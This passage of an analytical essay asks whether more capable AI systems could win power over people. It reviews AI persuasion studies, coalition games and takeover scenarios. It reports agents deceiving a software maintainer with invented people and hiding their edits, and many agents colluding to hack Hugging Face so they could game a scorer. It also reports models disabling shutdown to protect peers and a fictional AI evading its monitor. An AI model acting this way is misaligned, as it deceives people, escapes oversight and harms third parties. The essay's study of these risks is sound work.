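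The leadership findings give critics a better argument, because they suggest that rank depends on being understood. In Simonton's formula, a leader 10 standard deviations above the group has practically no influence, however good her ideas are. But Simonton assumes that leaders speak at their own level. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders could simplify their message without offending anyone, comprehension would no longer matter and more intelligence would always help. Language models already explain the same idea to a child or a specialist on request. Human leaders also lose respect when they talk down to people, but people who ask a machine for a simpler explanation don't seem to mind getting one.

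Simple words can't make every plan understandable, though. Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive would still have to ask the board to trust it. If it gave a simplified account that left out the real reasons, its influence would depend on its record or on deception.

People who expect superintelligence to bring power prefer to compare humans with chimpanzees, because that gap in intelligence is far wider than any gap between two people. But humans gained their power over chimpanzees through culture as well as intelligence, and they never won rank among them. A lone human who tried to lead a troop would probably get badly hurt. Cleverness can bring a chimpanzee rank within its own troop. In the 1960s Jane Goodall watched a low-ranking male called Mike become the top male by banging together empty kerosene cans from her camp as he charged at his rivals. But loggers and farmers didn't have to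 impress chimpanzees or communicate with them before clearing the forest, because they had tools and got their food, labour and permits from other humans. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore evidence for substitution, but it does little to show that a more intelligent agent would win the trust of a less intelligent one.

The comparison with humans and chimpanzees applies best to a large population of AI systems that has its own power stations and chip factories, because chimpanzees never built humans, owned the land humans lived on or had a switch that could turn humans off. Studies of Swedish managers are a better guide to AI systems that are somewhat more able than human experts and work inside human companies, where someone can fire them. Neither comparison is much help with the case in between, a system far more intelligent than any person that still runs on rented computers.

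## How well AI systems persuade people

If a clever newcomer can win people over by ability alone, we should see it first in persuasion. Language models work in words, their conversations cost almost nothing to run, and researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation, as they have now done with roughly 100,000 people. These experiments are much better evidence than the AI-box games because they had control groups and the researchers published what happened.

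### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test of AI persuasion so far. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either a person or an AI system such as Claude or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

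The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement compared with the control group, and how much more the AI systems raised it.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
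| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual did reliably better than the AI systems. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their effect on opinions did not rise significantly. The AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

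The lead disappeared only when the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, at which point they tied with the coached debaters. Normally an AI system wrote 294 words almost instantly, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. In a 14-minute conversation, saving time seems to be most of the advantage, although Davis objected to Bostrom that a machine that thinks ten times as fast merely saves time. The rules probably exaggerated this advantage somewhat, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, as real campaign staff can.

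In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude by 21p. Typing may not have suited the canvassers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better face to face, where rapport and the speaker's standing may count for more.

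### Winning by weight of claims

The AI systems mostly won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar pattern with 76,977 British participants and 19 models. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from research on human persuasion, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction.

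The 2025 study also tested whether bigger models persuade better. Bigger models did persuade better, but the gain was small. If developers use $k$ times as much computing power to train a model, the expected gain in points is

$$1.59\,\log_{10}k$$

A model trained with ten times the computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive. A ten-point gain from scale alone would require about two million times the computing power, if the trend continued that far. Computing power is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, but the result gives little support to the idea that persuasiveness rises sharply as models become more capable.

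Later training made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. In another test, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. If a small model can match a larger one this easily, a very intelligent AI system may not be much more persuasive than cheaper ones.

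Tailoring arguments to the listener helped surprisingly little. In an earlier experiment, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that weren't a tie. In the much larger 2025 study, giving models information about listeners' views, age and politics never added more than one point. (An assistant that has read someone's email for years knows far more than this, and neither experiment tested such an assistant.)

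The extra claims were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed an automated fact-check, but the rate for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. They didn't do the persuader much harm either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were false and how much participants felt the partner had made things up.

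### From an opinion to a favour

Agreement alone wouldn't give an AI system power, because people would also have to act on its behalf, sometimes at some risk to themselves.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI systems could persuade people to take small actions. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI systems ask some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to visit another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

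An AI system's effect on people's opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on whether they signed a petition, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So AI systems are good at getting sympathisers to act. An unknown AI system asking for support on its own behalf would have few sympathisers at first, although it could attach itself to a cause that already had many.

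The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 bonus. They found no sign that those who had talked to Claude donated more than the others.

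But people who use an AI assistant talk to it far more than once. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by $a$ points, and that a fraction $f$ of any shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

$$\frac{a}{1-f}$$

If $a$ is 10 points and 40% survives each month, monthly conversations lead to a shift of about 17 points and weekly conversations to about 52. The weekly figure is surely too high, because the tenth conversation on a subject won't move anyone as much as the first. Still, how often people have these conversations could easily matter more than how persuasive each one is. Nobody has yet tested this over months of ordinary use.

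Nearly all these participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, also tried to recruit listeners by advertising on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered $1 for a chat about politics, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages.

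Chen and colleagues found that older Claude models were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. They estimated that winning over a voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. This comparison strongly favors the chatbot, because they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that the video would be only 1% as effective as it was in the experiment, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the median guess of 14%, winning over a voter by video would cost about $7.

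An AI system that people already use wouldn't have to advertise to reach them, though. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics.

This is how far the measurements go:

| Outcome | Measured in experiments? | How long it lasted | Had people agreed to listen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed answer on a survey | Yes, many times | About 40% left after a month in one study, and about 14% after five to ten months in another | Yes, nearly always for pay |
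| A signature or a gift of up to £1 | Yes | No detectable effect on a second gift after about four and a half months | Yes, for pay |
| A risky favour | No | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Lasting loyalty | No | Unknown | Not applicable |

The closest thing to loyalty to an AI system so far is probably the protest over GPT-4o by users who had become attached to it over many conversations they chose to have.

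### The maintainer who refused

The clearest case of an AI system asking a stranger for a risky favour happened by accident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project.

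A human maintainer had to approve the change. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it looked up the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

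Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, this maintainer was not paid to listen, could have harmed the project's users by approving bad code, and could check the code without trusting whoever wrote it. The agent's invented supporters had no record of useful work, so the maintainer had little reason to believe them.

A patient human attacker succeeded where the agent failed. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts, which may have been fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and hid a back door in the software. Another programmer found it by luck in 2024. The pressure may have helped, but the useful work made handing over control look reasonable. An AI system could do similar work for hundreds of projects at once.

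One refusal is also weak evidence about how often such an approach would work. If one maintainer in a hundred would give in, an agent that approached a hundred independently would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though word of earlier attempts would probably spread. AISI says that in several of the cases it found, only human vigilance prevented success.

The incident may not be typical of the models' behaviour. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without breaking the rules. AISI also can't tell whether or when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

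### Vigilance and rival persuaders

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, ask for reasons, and keep track of who has been right before and whose interests match their own. On his account, propaganda mostly works on people already inclined to agree. This fits the behaviour of the maintainer and the people who scrolled past an invitation to chat.

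It fits less well with the finding that some participants didn't notice false claims. But they had little reason to check, because a wrong opinion about a policy does almost no harm to the person who holds it. We should expect people to be more careful when they stand to lose money or a job, though the experiments haven't tested that.

The philosopher Dan Williams describes a different obstacle in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*. He says people can reason well when they want the truth, but they often reason to win others over or protect their reputation. Groups also give status and trust to members who spread the group's beliefs. Like Hanson's point about loyalty, this suggests that winning an argument in private may not be enough. However, none of the experiments required anyone to defend a new opinion in front of friends.

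Williams also points out that a perfectly rational person can form false beliefs if she sees selective evidence or trusts the wrong source. Vigilance therefore protects people less when one system chooses most of what they read. Knowing that the system is an AI may not help much either. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or claimed to be human, although people do lose trust in a professor who admits to grading with AI.

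Rival persuaders could limit each other's influence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. In one experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour.

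Participants who had heard the case in favour then had a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In a later experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, one participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

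An earlier experiment had suggested that AI persuasion might favour the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But they tested only arguments against conspiracy theories. In the newer experiments, arguments against a theory did not consistently change beliefs more on average than arguments for it, although they more often produced very large changes.

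Two equally skilled AI systems on opposite sides might therefore roughly cancel out if the same people hear both. But the corrections had an advantage that a rival wouldn't have, because the researchers told participants that the first conversation had misled them. A rival can make the same accusation, but a liar can also make it against an honest system.

If the two sides do cancel out, the contest will depend on something else, such as which side people already trusted or which can afford to reach more of them. Social standing may matter more than before when everyone has an excellent persuader, as the critics would expect.

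Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could also give one side an advantage by deciding what their models will and won't argue for. This control can be useful. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Both results depend on a developer or user wanting the model to be honest, and on the model complying.

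### An adviser that rarely has to argue

In all these experiments, a stranger makes a case. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a very capable AI system would influence people differently. In the post's hypothetical example, a politician has an AI adviser that has been right again and again. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the system falsely tells her that a long-serving aide is undermining her.

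She has no special reason to doubt this claim, since many of the system's other surprising claims turned out to be true. It also seems to have independent support. Her chief of staff has noticed that the aide is rarely in the office, a think tank has published a report with graphs showing that his advice was poor, and voters are sending letters about an issue he told her to ignore. But AI systems helped write the report and many of the letters. When she asks for the case in the aide's defence, the system gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

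Mercier's account of vigilance is compatible with this scenario. If people keep track of who has been right, they will sensibly come to rely on an adviser that usually is. That record gives the system the standing that the critics say power requires, so it doesn't need to be unusually persuasive.

According to the post, even if people resist conclusions they dislike, an adviser can usually present its advice in a way that suits the listener's interests and identity, for example by telling a politician that it will help her win re-election. The experiments by Costello and colleagues offer a little support for this. Participants' trust in AI rose more after the model argued for a theory they half believed than after it argued against it. A politician who already half suspected her aide might likewise trust an AI more after it argued that her suspicion was right.

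An AI adviser that often lied to a politician would probably be caught. Suppose she checks a random 5% of its claims and a check always exposes a lie. A single lie then has a 95% chance of going undetected, but 50 lies have only about an 8% chance of all going undetected. She would do even better to check the claims behind her most important decisions, since a deceptive adviser would save its lies for those. But checking facts won't protect her from an adviser that tells the truth and leaves out whatever doesn't suit it.

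As a worst case, the post assumes that AI systems are already trying to deceive people, that their developers can't train this out of them, and that different systems may work together. It claims that most people would accept slightly crazy advice from such systems, and that this might be enough, though it doesn't predict that the systems would convince anyone of something absurd, such as that one plus one is three. No experiment has yet followed officials who depended on an AI adviser for years, so the claim rests on how people treat human advisers and on how quickly governments are adopting AI.

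The post's suggested remedies include placing rival AI systems where they can expose each other's lies, and not giving copies of one system a large shared memory. It warns that officials who add such checks may work more slowly than colleagues who trust the system, and lose out to them. The politician could also keep a human adviser who gets his information elsewhere, but that adviser may well be the aide the system wants her to dismiss.

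## Whether AI systems could form coalitions with each other

A politician can use one AI system to check another only if the two don't work together. If AI systems readily ally with each other, one that can't win over enough people might find allies among other AI systems instead. The critics could then be right that power requires a coalition but wrong that the coalition has to include people.

### Colonisers, horses and Atlantis

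Hanson expects rival AI systems to keep each other in check. A commenter on *Why not wait on AI risk* compares them to European colonial powers and thinks they would more likely combine against humans, even if they went on competing. European powers had fought each other for centuries, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without inviting any African ruler.

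The commenter also considers an alliance of humans and all the AI systems but one, and objects that another member of the alliance would have to be the next target. The commenter argues that if AI systems keep getting stronger and humans don't, humans will eventually be more of a burden than a help to their allies. AI systems would probably also want different things from humans, which makes humans against AI systems an obvious division. The commenter thinks that even AI systems no better than humans at coordinating would probably attempt a coup once they had a high chance of success.

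In what appears to be his own reply, Hanson accepts that AI systems could become powerful but not that they would naturally unite against humans. The discussion had turned to horses, which lost out to humans partly because they couldn't coordinate. But horses didn't build humans, and humans didn't start out working for particular horses, whereas humans build AI systems and each one starts out serving a particular owner. If one company's AI system sells chairs and another's buys them, the companies want opposite things, and a company whose system went easy on the other side would lose money and replace it. AI systems that trade also need property and contract rules, which Hanson hopes will protect humans too.

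The commenter replied with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Its cliffs make invasion impossible. By law, the islanders may use European tools but may not learn how they work, just as humans might use inventions that only AI systems understand. The islanders bring in more and more Europeans as slaves, servants and craftsmen. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. The commenter finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though the Europeans started out working for them.

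The story shows that a master gets little protection from a servant's low starting position if the servant has other loyalties. But the Europeans arrive with those loyalties, whereas developers have at least some control over what AI systems want. The commenter agrees that building the AI systems gives humans a huge advantage, provided they use it to make the systems safe or limit what they can do. So the two sides disagree less about whether AI systems could coordinate than about whether their aims will conflict with their owners'. AI systems that wanted what their owners wanted could coordinate very well without threatening anyone except their owners' competitors.

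### A majority game

A simple game shows how much humans could gain from a rivalry between AI systems. Humans have a strength of 1, and two AI blocs, A and B, have a strength of 5 each. A coalition wins if it has more than half of the total strength of 11, which means at least 6. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, including humans and either AI bloc.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures each party's bargaining power. Imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, exactly one party turns a minority into a majority. With $n$ parties there are $n!$ orders, and party $i$'s share of the power is

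$$\phi_i=\frac{\text{orders in which } i \text{ completes the majority}}{n!}$$

Three parties can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Strength after each joins | Who completes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, A, B | 1, 6, 11 | A |
| Humans, B, A | 1, 6, 11 | B |
| A, humans, B | 5, 6, 11 | Humans |
| A, B, humans | 5, 10, 11 | B |
| B, humans, A | 5, 6, 11 | Humans |
| B, A, humans | 5, 10, 11 | A |

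Humans complete the majority in two of the six orders in which the three groups could join a coalition, so they have a third of the bargaining power with only 9% of the strength. Each AI bloc needs one partner to reach a majority, and humans are as useful for that as the other bloc.

Now suppose there are three AI blocs with a strength of 4 each, and humans have a strength of 1. The total is 13, so a majority needs 7. Any two AI blocs have a majority without humans, and one bloc plus humans has only 5. Humans therefore never complete a majority in any of the 24 orders in which the parties could join, so their share is zero. They would get nothing in this game until they were as strong as one of the blocs.

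Having more rivals doesn't always make humans weaker. With four AI blocs of 4, humans get a fifth of the power, because they can break a tie between two pairs. But power that comes from breaking ties is fragile. In the first game, if A grew from 5 to 7, it would have a majority alone and humans would lose their third. If both blocs grew to 50 while humans stayed at 1, either could get a majority alone with a lead of just over 2% over the other. Nineteenth-century Siam was in a similar position. It stayed independent as a buffer between the British in Burma and the French in Indochina, though it gave up territory to both.

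The game leaves out trust, binding agreements and force. It treats every alliance as equally likely, but if A and B trust each other more than either trusts humans, they will ally and humans will get nothing. If A is instead loyal to its human owners, they will win with a combined strength of 6.

Without binding agreements, humans could lose even after choosing the winning side. Suppose they help A defeat B. A then has 5 against their 1 and can take everything. If A had instead joined B against the humans, it would still face an equal afterwards. So A may prefer humans as allies because they will be easy to betray later, and humans would do better to prevent either bloc from defeating the other. The game also assumes that the stronger side wins without losses. In a real conflict, a weak party might control the electricity supply, and two AI blocs might avoid a war that would destroy the chips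 they both run on.

### How AI systems might keep their promises

The commenter expects AI systems to be better than humans at keeping agreements, partly because they might be able to read each other's source code. Yudkowsky similarly expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans couldn't reason reliably about their code.

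The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both betray, they get 1 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each. The result can change if each player instead submits a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing. Such a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and betray otherwise. If both players submit this program, they both cooperate without needing a court to enforce an agreement. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then betray.

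Current AI systems are much harder to understand than this program. A language model has billions of weights, and researchers can't reliably predict its behavior from them. Sleeper agents, which hide their aims, would be a problem for an AI ally as well as a human employer. Showing someone a model's weights also doesn't prove that the same weights will be running tomorrow. A more capable AI system might solve these problems, but humans could then use similar tools to check the AI systems they deal with.

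Copies may not need to read each other. Suppose that a player in the prisoner's dilemma thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability $p$. It can expect $3p$ points if it cooperates and $p+5(1-p)$ if it betrays, so cooperating is better when

$$3p>5-4p,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac57\approx 0.71$$

Near-identical copies given the same information could easily pass this threshold. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, but language models may do so anyway. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a research programme that compares ways of sustaining cooperation between AI agents. An early preprint from the programme reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

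However, copies don't always have the same goals, because many of a model's goals come from its instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same piece of software into a different programming language. Their jobs conflicted, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on something it had seen in real use.

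Humans also have trouble making promises that AI systems can rely on. No court would enforce a person's promise to let an AI system keep its earnings or avoid retraining. An AI system choosing between human and AI allies might therefore prefer other AI systems even if their promises were only slightly more reliable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents worked together without permission. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone. Many of the exercises were impossible. Some agents noticed signs of others on a shared system and started leaving messages there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company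 that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for clues about how an automated scorer would mark their exercises, so they could fool it.

The agents organised themselves quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent that was working on the same exercise and had far more of its computing budget left. This successor gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed rules for shared files, such as naming an owner, asking others to hold off and allowing a veto. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least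 one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Some agents risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. METR saw no free-riding and only a few explicit trades. But many of the sacrifices were small, since volunteers often believed they had already lost their chance of a good score. One agent that still had a chance devised a risky experiment, let others try it, then cancelled its own attempt to protect its score.

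The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack also suggest shared interests more than loyalty. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. These systems found that 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. METR didn't check these classifications in detail. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

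The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the coalition's agents became more capable by using what others had shared. METR thinks they reached some milestones that no single agent could have reached. But they also spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, even though they had found a way to produce correct answers within hours and could have received full marks by submitting them. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. METR suspects that an outside process ended them. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so their coalition could last only as long as OpenAI kept them running.

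None of the agents whose records METR examined tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in a thousand. So either each agent's chance was much lower, or their choices weren't independent, as we should expect of copies. Some also saw no easy way to reach a human. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued because its own exercise was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". But agents could also restrain each other. When one asked whether it could email a researcher to request data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

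These agents had unusually good conditions for a coalition. About 95% were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar exercises and believed they faced the same scorer, so a trick that helped one would help the others. They often understood messages that looked too short to make sense alone. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents working for competing banks would have much less in common. METR mentions that other companies' agents have set up message boards too, which suggests that the habit isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models. It doesn't suggest that agents from different companies would join the same board.

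The agents also weren't trying to overthrow anyone. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans rather than from automated checks. They attacked Hugging Face anyway because it might have had something useful. Similarly, European powers could divide up Africans' land without hating them, as long as they agreed with each other and ignored everyone else.

### Models from different developers

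Some experiments have offered models from different companies the chance to ally. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had models play two games, a bluffing card game and a game about looking after a shared orchard. They offered each model a secret advantage, either a private channel or strategic hints, that it could share with one partner, and told it the offer was unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time.

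The partner also had to agree. The table shows how four of the models, all from different developers, responded to offers of secret hints.

| Model | Accepted the offer | Usual choice of partner | Alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (97%) | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95%) | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | GPT-4.1 (99%) | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | None | 0% |

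These models proposed alliances to models from other developers. Claude's refusals stopped most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 proposed, but only because each could ask just one partner. If they could have asked Gemini next, it would probably have accepted.

Claude's refusals also depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same offers without calling them unfair, it accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. It had also refused fair tools that were open to every player, so it may have been reacting to how the offers looked rather than to the harm. Without an explicit instruction to maximise its score, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

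*Colosseum* (2026) tested whether agents would collude without being asked to. It gave two agents in a cooperative group a secret channel and ordinary instructions. In 58% of models, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the group, compared with 79% when the instructions called for collusion. The 58% is weak evidence of collusion, since luck alone would give about half of the models a positive result. On a judge's separate score, only 11% of models showed clear collusion under ordinary instructions, compared with 79% under instructions to collude.

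Agents can also fail to cooperate when they should. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found failures even when agents were instructed to help each other and helping had no downside for the helper. If AI systems can't reliably share information when everyone wants them to, a secret alliance between rivals should be harder still, because its members would also distrust each other and be tempted to defect. This difficulty may not last long, because companies want agents that work well together and are paying researchers to build them.

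A few results look more like loyalty. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested would disobey instructions in order to protect another model, for example by disabling a shutdown process or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity would make a coalition against humans more likely, whereas a general aversion to harm should make one less likely because it would protect people too. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by testing whether the same models would break the same rules to protect a person.

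## Where takeover scenarios depend on human cooperation

Even a coalition of AI systems would start out on computers that people own, power and repair. Anyone who writes a takeover scenario has to explain how the AI gets from there to a point where what people do no longer matters. Until then, the AI needs people to trust it, obey it, trade with it or fail to notice it. Two scenarios from 2025 are detailed enough to show where the AI depends on people. Their writers want to convince readers that a takeover is possible, so they have no reason to exaggerate that dependence.

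### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story as an example rather than a prediction. A company called DeepAI sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematics problems using all the company's chips at once. A smaller AI watches for forbidden plans, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise.

| Step | What people have to do | How Sable gets them to do it | Assumption |
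|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out | Release a product trained with Sable's help | It hides its aims, and DeepAI wants something to sell | Delegation |
| Getting computers | Rent them out without asking who the customer is | It pays with stolen cryptocurrency | Substitution |
| Getting helpers | Do it favours | Some users believe they are in a relationship with it | Social skill |
| Staying ahead | Keep building new versions of Sable | It manipulates and hacks DeepAI, and quietly sabotages rivals | Social skill and substitution |
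| Getting far more computers | Hand over chips, and let barely monitored AI do much of the economy's work | It secretly starts an epidemic, then helps find cures | Delegation under pressure |
| Doing without people | Nothing | Robots or nanotechnology now keep its computers running | Substitution |

Even Sable, which outwits everyone, needs human workers for most of the story. It refrains from killing everyone earlier because its data centres would fail without people to maintain them.

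The epidemic is the shakiest step. People give Sable chips because they need cures, much as Hobbes's frightened people gather round whoever can protect them. But during the covid-19 pandemic, governments paid vaccine makers billions without letting them run anything else. A government that suspected an AI system of causing the outbreak would presumably start switching AI systems off. (Unlike a vaccine maker, though, Sable can also do the jobs of people who are ill.)

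A reviewer who had worked on the other story thought most of this drama was unnecessary. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a new technique makes one AI dangerous almost overnight, but he thought it more likely that several systems would improve over years. He also thought they were answering an old objection, that people would be too sensible to let an AI run the economy. He expected companies to hand over control because it would be profitable.

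### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two others, works more like that. An invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while a Chinese rival trails by two months. In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find circumstantial evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The story then splits into two branches, and the table follows the one the writers found more plausible, in which the company carries on despite the evidence.

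| Date | What people have to do | How the AI gets them to do it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 despite the warning | It barely has to act, because a committee fears losing to China | Delegation |
| November 2027 | Accept a successor, Agent-5, whose design they can't follow | Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations | Delegation, helped by deception |
| Late 2027 | Give Agent-5 more independence and let it advise senior officials | It offers excellent advice, selected evidence and political favours | Social skill and delegation |
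| 2028 | Put it into the armed forces, and fund and build its factories | Each country fears the other's weapons, and the factories pay very well | Delegation |
| 2029 | Replace both countries' systems with a joint one | The AI systems present it as a peace deal but design it to serve themselves | Social skill and delegation |
| 2030 | Let its factories expand, and after that nothing | It has captured the government and has enough robots to kill everyone | Substitution |

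In this scenario, a committee of ten people from the company and the government votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. By then OpenBrain is very unpopular and many legislators want to stop AI, but none of them has a vote on the committee. Critics who say that power requires support are right about this scenario too, but the support of six committee members is enough.

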